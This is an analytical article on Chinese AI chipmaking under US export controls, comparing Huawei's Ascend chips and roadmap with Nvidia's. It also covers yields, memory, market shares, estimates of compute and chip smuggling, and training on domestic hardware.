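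How much being cut off harms China depends on how much its engineers rely on unpublished knowledge. An AI researcher with an open model has most of what they need to build on it, except enough chips. A process engineer who reads about a new transistor still lacks the recipe for making millions of them without defects, and would normally learn it from colleagues, suppliers or the technicians who service the machines. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to give that kind of help to China's advanced chip factories. Chinese chipmaking is therefore much closer than Chinese AI research to the isolation Soviet engineers experienced.

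## What Chinese chipmakers can build under export controls

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing organisations on its Entity List. They were responsible for Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer, and US officials believed that China used such machines for nuclear weapons research. Tianhe-2 ran on Intel processors, and the US had already refused Intel a licence to supply newer ones that would have roughly doubled its speed. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking, which it held until 2018. Its 40,960 processors were designed in China, and it ran the ranking's test almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2.

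The designers of TaihuLight, a popular example of a ban that backfired, must have started years before the ban. Chinese processors of the same family had already powered a smaller supercomputer in 2011. TaihuLight also had slow memory. On a benchmark that depends more on moving data than on arithmetic, it reached about 0.3% of its peak speed and finished behind an older Japanese machine with less than a tenth of that peak. Tianhe-2 is a fairer test of the ban's effect. Its engineers designed their own chip to replace the missing Intel parts, and the upgraded machine appeared in the ranking in 2018, about three years later than planned.

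The 2015 ban covered finished processors, but Chinese chip factories could still buy foreign tools. The controls since 2022 are much harder to design around because they also cover tools and memory.

### Printing fine patterns with older machines

A chip factory builds transistors and wiring in dozens of layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer. The factory then cuts the wafer into rectangular dies, and a packaging plant mounts one or more of them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). American, Dutch and Japanese controls are strictest on lithography. They also cover HBM but leave much of packaging unrestricted.

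The wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern one exposure can print:

half the distance between neighbouring lines = *k* × wavelength / *NA*

*NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and *k* depends on the process but can't go below 0.25. Deep-ultraviolet machines use 193 nm light and have an *NA* of up to 1.35, so in one exposure they can't print lines closer than about 72 nm apart, and in practice factories manage about 80 nm. The tightest wires on a 7 nm chip are about 40 nm apart. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and can print such wires in one exposure. Only ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has not let it export them to China.

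Engineers can still print finer patterns with the older machines by using several passes, which is called multiple patterning. In one common version, they print lines 80 nm apart, coat the sides of each line with a thin film, and etch the original lines away. This leaves two thin walls of film for each line, with the walls 40 nm apart. Repeating the process reduces the spacing to 20 nm. More passes then cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

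Every pass takes time and can introduce a defect. Suppose a chip has ten very fine layers and each pass ruins 1% of the dies. With one EUV pass per layer, 90% of the dies survive (0.99¹⁰), compared with 67% with four passes per layer on older machines (0.99⁴⁰). The older machines also spend four times as long on those layers, so the factory makes fewer wafers.

TSMC used multiple patterning for its first 7 nm chips in 2018 and switched to EUV once it could. China's SMIC has had to push multiple patterning further. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips, fits 224 million. TSMC reached roughly SMIC's density in 2019, so by this measure SMIC is six or seven years behind.

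SMIC's next process, N+4, should be about 20% denser than its current one, at 137 million transistors per square millimeter. TSMC plans a 1.6 nm process for 2028, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to stay about double SMIC's through 2030.

China's own lithography machines are at an earlier stage. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a deep-ultraviolet machine from a Shanghai start-up, Yuliangsheng. The machine would protect SMIC if it lost its Dutch machines, but would not print finer patterns. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI expects domestic EUV machines only after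 2030.

### Why large dies fail

AI chips need a lot of silicon, and large dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random with an average of *D* per square centimetre, the share of dies of area *A* that have none is:

yield = *e*^(−*D* × *A*)

Epoch AI illustrates this with Huawei's Kirin 9020, a phone chip of 137 mm². If 70% of these dies work, the defect rate *D* is 0.26 per cm². The table applies the same rate to larger dies. Its counts of good dies per wafer do not account for waste around the edge.

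| Die | Area, mm² | Share that work | Good dies per 300 mm wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 | 70% (assumed) | 361 |
| Ascend 950, one of two logic dies | 400 | 35% | 62 |
| Ascend 910C, one of two logic dies | 665 | 18% | 19 |
| Close to the largest printable die | 800 | 12% | 11 |

At this defect rate, a wafer yields enough working dies for 31 Ascend 950s but only 9 chips with dies the size of the 910C's. Each 950 contains 40% less silicon than one of those chips, but a wafer of 950s still yields twice as much working silicon in total.

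SMIC's defect rate is not public. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that less than half of SMIC's 7 nm chips work, against 90% of TSMC's. If half of the 665 mm² dies worked, the formula would give 66% for the 400 mm² dies, and the smaller size would help much less. The formula is too pessimistic for AI chips, because a manufacturer can switch off a faulty section and sell the rest, as Huawei does. The 950's design has 36 processing cores, and Huawei sells some versions with 32 or 28.

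TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) presents smaller dies in advanced packages as the way for Chinese firms to get reasonable yields and large volumes. But this makes chips depend more on their packaging, and a packaging failure wastes several good dies at once.

### Memory

With HBM, the difficulty is instead in stacking the memory dies. Each stack has eight or more, ground very thin and connected by copper-filled holes that carry signals from one to the next. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer goes on correctly 98% of the time, 85% of eight-layer stacks and 78% of twelve-layer stacks work.

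The main Chinese manufacturers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are CXMT and the smaller XMC. Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind the frontier and assumes that it is now good enough for Huawei's 950DT, which needs at least HBM3. Nvidia's H100 used HBM3 in 2022, so the lag is about four years. Chinese manufacturers are doing better in ordinary memory. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-owned Global Times, reports that in September 2026 CXMT announced mass production of its fifth generation of memory technology, along with two new chips that use LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones.

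### Huawei's chips so far

The 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can do. A teardown found logic dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. Huawei had obtained about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through another Chinese firm, Sophgo, and Chinese buyers had stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before the American ban on it. Earlier accounts said the Chinese chipmaker SMIC made the 910C's dies, and some units may well contain them, but the chips in the teardown show what Huawei's designers could do with Taiwanese manufacturing.

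Huawei's 2026 chip, the 950, depends much more on SMIC, which probably explains its smaller dies. Huawei also split it into two versions according to the memory it could get. The 950PR is for prefill, when an AI model processes the user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The 950DT is for decode, when the model generates its answer piece by piece and has to read its parameters from memory for each piece.

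Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* (2025) called that a bold claim, and Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR. In a photograph said to show the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read data, is 1.6 terabytes a second (TB/s), half that of the 910C. The evidence is indirect, but the design makes sense either way, because Huawei used slower memory where speed mattered less and saved its scarce high-speed HBM for the 950DT.

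The next table compares manufacturers' peak speeds for Huawei's chips and Nvidia's best chips of the same year, in trillions of operations a second. Chips run faster on less precise numbers, so a chip's 4-bit speed is much higher than its 16-bit speed.

| Huawei chip | Peak speed | Nvidia's best | Ratio gap | First Nvidia chip as fast | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910, 2019 | 256 at 16 bits | V100, 125 | 0.5 | A100, 2020 | Huawei a year ahead |
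| 910B, 2022 | 376 at 16 bits | H100, 989 | 2.6 | H100, 2022 | None |
| 910C, 2024 | 752 at 16 bits | B200, 2,250 | 3.0 | H100, 2022 | 2 years |
| 950DT, 2026 | 2,000 at 4 bits | B300, 13,500 | 6.8 | H100, 2022, at 8 bits | 4 years |

Nvidia's Rubin, scheduled for the second half of 2026, is 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's 950DT. The lag for the 910B is misleading because Nvidia went from 312 to 989 teraflops in one generation, so its first chip to pass the 910B was already nearly three times as fast.

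Huawei was ahead of Nvidia on paper in 2019, when TSMC openly made its chips on a newer process than Nvidia was using, but it has fallen further behind with each generation since. The 910C is exactly twice as fast as the 910B because it puts two dies in one package, so the dies themselves had not improved. The 950DT is slower than the 910C at 16 bits, with about 550 trillion operations a second compared with 752 trillion. Huawei traded that speed for smaller dies and better handling of 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which the 910C lacked.

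The gap is much smaller in memory bandwidth, which is 8 TB/s on the B300 and 4 TB/s on the 950DT. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 years. At those rates, a chip with a four-year lead would have about 7 times the arithmetic speed and 2.3 times the memory bandwidth. Both ratios are close to the B300's lead over the 950DT.

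### The roadmap to 2029

Huawei originally planned to release the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027 and the 970 at the end of 2028 (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026, it split the 960 into two chips and scheduled both earlier, with the 960DT due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (Deccan Chronicle, *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips*, 2026). The 4-bit speed Huawei gave for the 960PR was double what people had expected (Shilov, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, 2026).

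The Huawei figures below for 2027 onwards come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Speeds are in petaflops, or thousands of trillions of operations a second.

| Chip | Launch | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2 | None | 3.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | Late 2024 | About 4.5 | About 9 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | Not compared | About 35 | 22 |
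| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 38.4 |

If Huawei keeps to this plan, its lag will depend on what a customer needs. At 8 bits, the 960DT will match the H100 more than four years later, and the 970 will still be slower than the B200 of 2024. At 4 bits, the 960PR will come close to the B200 just under three years after that chip, and the 970 will slightly exceed the B300 about three years after it. In memory bandwidth, the 960DT will pass the B200 a little more than two years after that chip, while the 960PR will be worse than the H100. Epoch AI's estimate of three to four years is fair for arithmetic. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) accounts for the faster schedule and still projects a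 lag of around four years through 2030.

Much of the planned gain comes from lower-precision number formats. Between the 950 and the 970, 4-bit speed rises sevenfold but 8-bit speed only 3.6-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues similarly find that Nvidia's progress looks nearly twice as fast when comparisons mix formats. Customers benefit from the higher 4-bit speed only if their models still work well at that precision.

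Chinese factories may also struggle to supply the 960DT's memory. Nvidia's B300 gets 1 TB/s from each of its eight stacks. A 960DT with eight stacks would need 1.2 TB/s from each, and Chinese factories would have to reach that speed within months of first supplying Huawei with HBM in quantity. Huawei could use more stacks, but that would use up scarce memory faster. It has so far kept to its dates for the 950, which is some reason to take the plan seriously, but a launch date doesn't guarantee volume. The first 950PR cards on sale also ran at about 1.6 petaflops at 4 bits, below the 2 petaflops Huawei had advertised.

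### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei also tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the 910C chips across 16 racks so they work almost as one machine, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, the Huawei system has about 1.8 times the arithmetic speed of 72 Nvidia B200s. It uses 5.3 times as many chips, which together draw 3.7 times as much power, not counting the network. A buyer with cheap electricity and no access to Nvidia may find that acceptable.

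Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is meant to link 8,192 chips. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed at the same time. Nobody can do that affordably with thousands of chips, so Huawei arranges them in levels, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod and 8 pods to the system. Data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. Programmers can reduce the congestion by keeping most traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network, but not how much data the network can carry from one half of the machine to the other, which customers would need to know to judge it.

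Large systems are also hard to assemble, and Huawei's working machines have been smaller than the ones it announced. In July 2026 it exhibited an Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Atlas 960 it presented in September links up to 4,096 chips, down from the 15,488 planned in 2025.

The 960 system uses near-packaged optics, which put the parts that turn electrical signals into light right beside the processor, and Huawei says no other company has built a linked system this way (Li (2026), in *Huawei Connect 2026*). Wallstreetcn reports that 5,500 of these units replace 48,000 conventional plug-in modules and save more than 550 kilowatts.

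### Stacking logic

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack one layer of transistors on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of SMIC's N+4 could fit up to 274 million transistors per square millimetre of chip area, more than N3P. Signals would also travel shorter distances, because short vertical connections can replace long wires across the die. Huawei says that its first phone chip with LogicFolding, from 2026, is 54% denser than its predecessor, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher peak clock speed. The first Ascend chip with LogicFolding is due in 2030, and Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process in 2031.

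Huawei's transistor density figures are hard to compare with TSMC's. Huawei reports 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2025 phone chip, while Epoch AI gives 113 million for SMIC's best process, so Huawei and Epoch AI probably count transistors differently.

Stacking large AI dies is much harder than stacking phone chips. If a factory bonds whole wafers together, it can't remove the bad dies first, and both dies in a stack have to work. At the defect rate from the earlier example, 49% of stacked Kirins would work, compared with about 12% of stacked 400 mm² dies and under 2% of stacked 800 mm² dies, not counting bonding faults. A factory could instead test the dies and bond only the good ones, but this is slower. An AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps ten for a phone chip, and the heat from one layer has to escape through the other.

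Export controls leave Chinese firms fairly free to stack layers of logic. They can buy most of the machines that align and bond wafers, and China has long been strong in packaging. At the Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, China's share of sales rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But American controls cover the tools that fill the vertical connections between layers with metal, and Huawei would need those tools for stacks of three or more layers. Nvidia is also expected to stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, on a 1.6 nm process. Epoch AI estimates that two such layers would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre.

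### Real innovation or expensive workaround?

If Huawei could buy anything, it would have little use for multiple patterning at this density, because EUV does the same job with fewer steps and fewer defects. It would probably also have little use for the 950's small dies and the 950PR's slow memory. Both are sensible ways of coping with a shortage, much as the designers of the Soviet PS-2000 succeeded by choosing chips already in production. A competitor with TSMC's factories and Korean memory would gain little by copying them.

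Firms with full access to foreign technology are also working on near-packaged optics, 4-bit arithmetic and stacked logic. Google, which faces no such controls, already links 9,216 of its own AI chips in one system. Huawei may have moved faster on optics because its weak chips made large systems more urgent, as the theory of directed technical change predicts. But it would have needed better optics anyway, so the controls probably affected the timing of its work more than the direction.

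Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese AI strategy institute, told the Global Times that China had made significant progress in chip design but still lagged in advanced manufacturing. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thinks China is narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia through packaging, optical networks and designing software and hardware together, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Chan may be right about whole systems, even though the single-chip gap, measured as a ratio, more than doubled between Huawei's 910C and 950DT.

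The best evidence for Chan's view so far comes from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that uses Huawei's chips. In December 2026 it said that its M4 model produced 1,589 tokens (pieces of text) a second per chip on the 950DT, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300, a system built around the B300 (Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). The model stores some of its working data on solid-state drives because HBM is scarce. The claim is plausible, since generating text depends mostly on memory bandwidth, where the 950DT trails by only a factor of two. But MiniMax compared different models on different chips, so the result could be due to an efficient model. Software matters at least as much. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another.

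Cost is the weakest part of the case for Huawei. Epoch AI guesses that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei has since raised the 950DT's price by 60%, blaming tight component supplies. If Epoch AI's guess was right before the increase, the B300 now offers over five times as much arithmetic and 1.6 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar.

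## How much AI computing power China makes, buys and uses

Chinese companies are quickly switching to domestic AI chips, although Nvidia's offer more computing power for the money. In 2025, Chinese customers received about 4 million AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Chinese makers supplied 41% of them, according to data from the market research firm IDC reported in Pan and Chen's *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share was 34% and Huawei's was 28%, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

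| Maker | Chips, 2025 | Share | Chips, first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | About 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | About 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | About 80,000 | 4% |
| AMD and smaller Chinese makers | About 490,000 | 12% | About 440,000 | 22% |

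The 2026 numbers for the smaller firms are their market shares multiplied by a total of about 2 million chips. If AMD has kept the 4% it had in 2025, Chinese makers now supply about 62% of the market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that another research firm, TrendForce, expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. IDC put the foreign share at 59% in 2025, so the two firms are clearly counting different things, but both found Chinese chips gaining share quickly.

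A count of chips also leaves out large differences in their speed. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, estimates that Nvidia's H20 and the average T-Head chip each have about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. Nvidia's B200, which the US bans from China, has about 2.5 times an H100's speed, so one smuggled B200 adds about as much computing power as 17 H20s.

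It is unclear which Nvidia chips IDC counted in 2026. IDC did not specify whether its total included the B200 and the newer B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese news report. H20 sales did not resume after Beijing restricted them in 2025, and few H200s had arrived by July. Some of the 678,000 chips may have come from old stocks and others from smugglers. If many were B200s, Nvidia's share of the computing power that China added was well above 34%.

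### Huawei's output next to Nvidia's

The market that Chinese makers are winning is small by world standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Huawei's 2026 output will equal about 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power, and Nvidia's about 23 million. Nvidia's total is about 26 times Huawei's because it will make about four times as many chips and its average chip will be about 6.6 times as fast. Across Epoch AI's range of uncertainty, Huawei will make at most 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

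The estimate of Huawei's chip numbers is probably about right. IDC counted 812,000 chips in 2025, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projected 805,000. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million in 2026. The speed of each chip is less certain, because H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic, usually with 8-bit numbers. They overstate Huawei's performance where its software wastes some of the chips' speed, and understate it on tasks that depend on memory bandwidth, since the 950DT has slightly more than the H100.

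Epoch AI arrived at 1.5 million chips by adding up the memory that Huawei could get.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory | About 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM from stockpiles and smugglers | About 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | About 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | About 40,000 |

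The last column multiplies Epoch AI's chip numbers by each chip's speed. On these figures, about 40% of the computing power that Huawei makes in 2026 depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. The market share of Chinese-branded chips therefore overstates how far China has replaced foreign technology.

Broadcom, an American supplier like Nvidia, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei will make in the whole year.

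### Why estimates of China's share run from 5% to 15%

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about a quarter. The figure for China is the lowest of the common estimates. It includes the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China had bought, but not smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese makers or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

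ChinaTalk tried to include everything and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). The next table adds ChinaTalk's categories one at a time and shows each running total as a share of Epoch AI's worldwide figure of 20 million.

| Category added | H100-equivalents | Running total | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 460,000 | 2% |
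| Huawei's chips | 700,000 | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Other Chinese makers' chips | 200,000 | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | 1.03 million | 2.84 million | 14% |

Most of the disagreement between published figures disappears when they cover the same categories. Epoch AI's 5% estimate is close to the running total once Huawei's chips are added. Its newer estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, is that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The 10% figure is close to the total for all chips inside China, probably because customs data can include smuggled chips. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

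Estimates of China's computing power also depend on whether chips are counted by owner, location or user. Oracle, an American company, has a data centre in Malaysia that serves ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The chips there count towards China's total only if the estimate goes by user.

Two other figures, 11% and 15%, come from Epoch AI's database of known AI supercomputers and measure their speed with 16-bit numbers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, put China's share at about 15%. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* later used 482 systems with known locations and got 10.8%. These shares depend on how many systems each country's companies disclose, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the database's Chinese numbers as lower bounds. The fall from 15% to 11% may therefore reflect more American announcements as well as more American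 chips, and the close match with the customs estimate is partly luck.

China's share would look larger again if it were measured by electricity use. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, Huawei's CloudMatrix system uses about twice as much power as Nvidia's B200s for the same arithmetic. A country with 10% of the world's arithmetic speed, all of it on CloudMatrix systems, would account for nearly 19% of the power if everyone else used B200s.

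Two other figures lend some support to ChinaTalk's estimates. A colleague, Nick Corvino, separately estimated how much computing power China's AI models need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. One of ChinaTalk's readers pointed out that a Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials were counting 16-bit speed, that is about 1.6 million H100s, not far from ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

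The number of rented chips is the weakest part of the estimate. ChinaTalk gives a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and American cloud companies would not tell it how much they rent to Chinese customers. The delay in sending data to and from China probably doesn't prevent Chinese companies from using these chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk suggests it does. The chips in a training run mostly exchange data with others in the same building, so the distance to engineers in Beijing hardly matters. China's rules on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

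### How researchers estimate smuggling

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates them from both ends of the trade. For chips leaving the legal supply chain, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing by the end of 2025. Two cases account for nearly 90% of this. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company, mostly for resale in China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centres.

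Epoch AI then discounts the allegations, since courts have not ruled on most of them and some chips may never have reached China. It also adds an estimate of undetected smuggling. Based on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, it guesses that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but it allows for anything from about 10% to 60% or more. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at a 60% detection rate and 1.5 million at a 10% rate.

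Resellers in China offer smuggled chips, and reporters found 70 to 100 such sellers in 2024. Epoch AI estimates how many chips they sell by multiplying the likely number of sellers by the likely number of chips each one handles. For example, 75 sellers handling 1,600 chips each per year would sell 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then raises the result by about a fifth to account for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

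Estimates from the supply end give a median of 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, and estimates from the resale end give 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, China would have got more computing power from smuggling than from legal imports and domestic production combined.

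Other estimates are similar, but they offer little independent confirmation because they share data and methods. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk used that figure in its own total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method for counting resellers. The estimates can also change a lot when new smuggling cases are discovered. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

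Direct evidence exists on a much smaller scale. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers got the chips as part of larger contracts with little-known companies.

### A Huawei data centre seen from orbit

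Satellite images give a rough check on how many domestic chips are in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so analysts can estimate a building's power use from its cooling equipment, then how many chips that power could run. They judge whether a building is operating by checking whether its cooling tower fans are spinning. A spinning fan appears with coloured smears around it because the satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments.

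Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. The first AI building was running by June 2025, with about 42 megawatts of power for computing equipment and 19,000 H100-equivalents. By August 2026 three buildings had 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, at an estimated cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to bring the total to about 104,000 H100-equivalents in December.

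Epoch AI can't tell from cooling towers which chips are inside or how many racks are full. It assumes the chips are Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, based partly on company disclosures, and uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area. The estimate could easily be some way off, but the gap with the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, is far bigger than any likely error. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, so Colossus 2 must have more than a million H100-equivalents, which is more than Huawei will make in all of 2026.

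### Running and training models on Ascend chips

Huawei's software has been a serious handicap for its customers. Blablová and Rahman describe the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips with officials' encouragement and failed, even with help from Huawei engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference, the running of a finished model.

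Few Chinese developers were known to have trained models on Chinese chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found only two models that had been developed exclusively in China and trained on Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found only one notable developer, Zhipu AI, that had documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips. But it found no information on the hardware used for at least 40% of top models, so other developers may have used Ascends without disclosing it.

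In April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model and said it had optimized V4 for Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had done some of the training on Ascends. That could mean pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens at great expense, or the cheaper post-training that refines it. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham 2026) assesses which is more likely, using a leaked transcript of a four-hour meeting in July between investors and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

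Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham estimates that this many Huawei chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day with the smaller V4 Flash model, or 3 to 5 trillion with the larger V4 Pro. Demand for DeepSeek's paid services is probably 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers and run much of its post-training, but the transcript doesn't prove that they were used for pre-training. DeepSeek's allocation is only about 1% of the chips Huawei expects to make this year.

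Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip holds for some tasks only. Cunningham compares the Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300:

- The GB300 has about twice the memory capacity and bandwidth.
- In inference it is about three times as productive, although the two use roughly the same energy per token.
- In large training runs it is eight to ten times as productive.

Training is harder for Huawei than inference because it needs more arithmetic and thousands of chips have to exchange updates constantly, so one slow or broken machine can hold up all the others. If MiniMax's results on the 950DT are due to the chip rather than the model, the inference gap would be much smaller.

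The best evidence that Chinese chips can handle a large training run comes from Meituan, a food delivery and local services company. In June 2026 it disclosed that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. For each token, though, LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its parameters. Cunningham estimates the work with a standard approximation:

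calculations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens = 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵

Meituan said that its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, which rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 but not the older 910B. Running at 30% of peak speed, as Cunningham assumes, a 910B does about 10¹⁹ calculations a day, so the run would need about a million chip-days. Interruptions raise this to perhaps 1.7 million, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. Meituan's account is therefore consistent, and Chinese chips that had been available for years could handle a run of this size.

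But 50,000 910Bs have the arithmetic speed of only about 17,000 H100s, and Cunningham reports that LongCat performs at the level of models such as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, below the frontier. Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took or how much time it lost to failures. Kimi K3, a stronger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, probably used more than twice as much computing. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model like K3 in about 49 days (range 33 to 146), while 50,000 GB300s could theoretically do it in five. The final run may use a fifth or less of the computing a developer needs, because engineers first have to test many smaller versions.

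### Purchasing rules and what buyers prefer

Chinese demand for domestic chips comes partly from the government. In 2025 Beijing began a new round of spending on AI infrastructure, and many of the local computing centres that followed came with implicit instructions to "buy Chinese", Pan and Chen reported. These instructions and Beijing's import licences for Nvidia chips shelter domestic chipmakers much as Brazil's import permits did.

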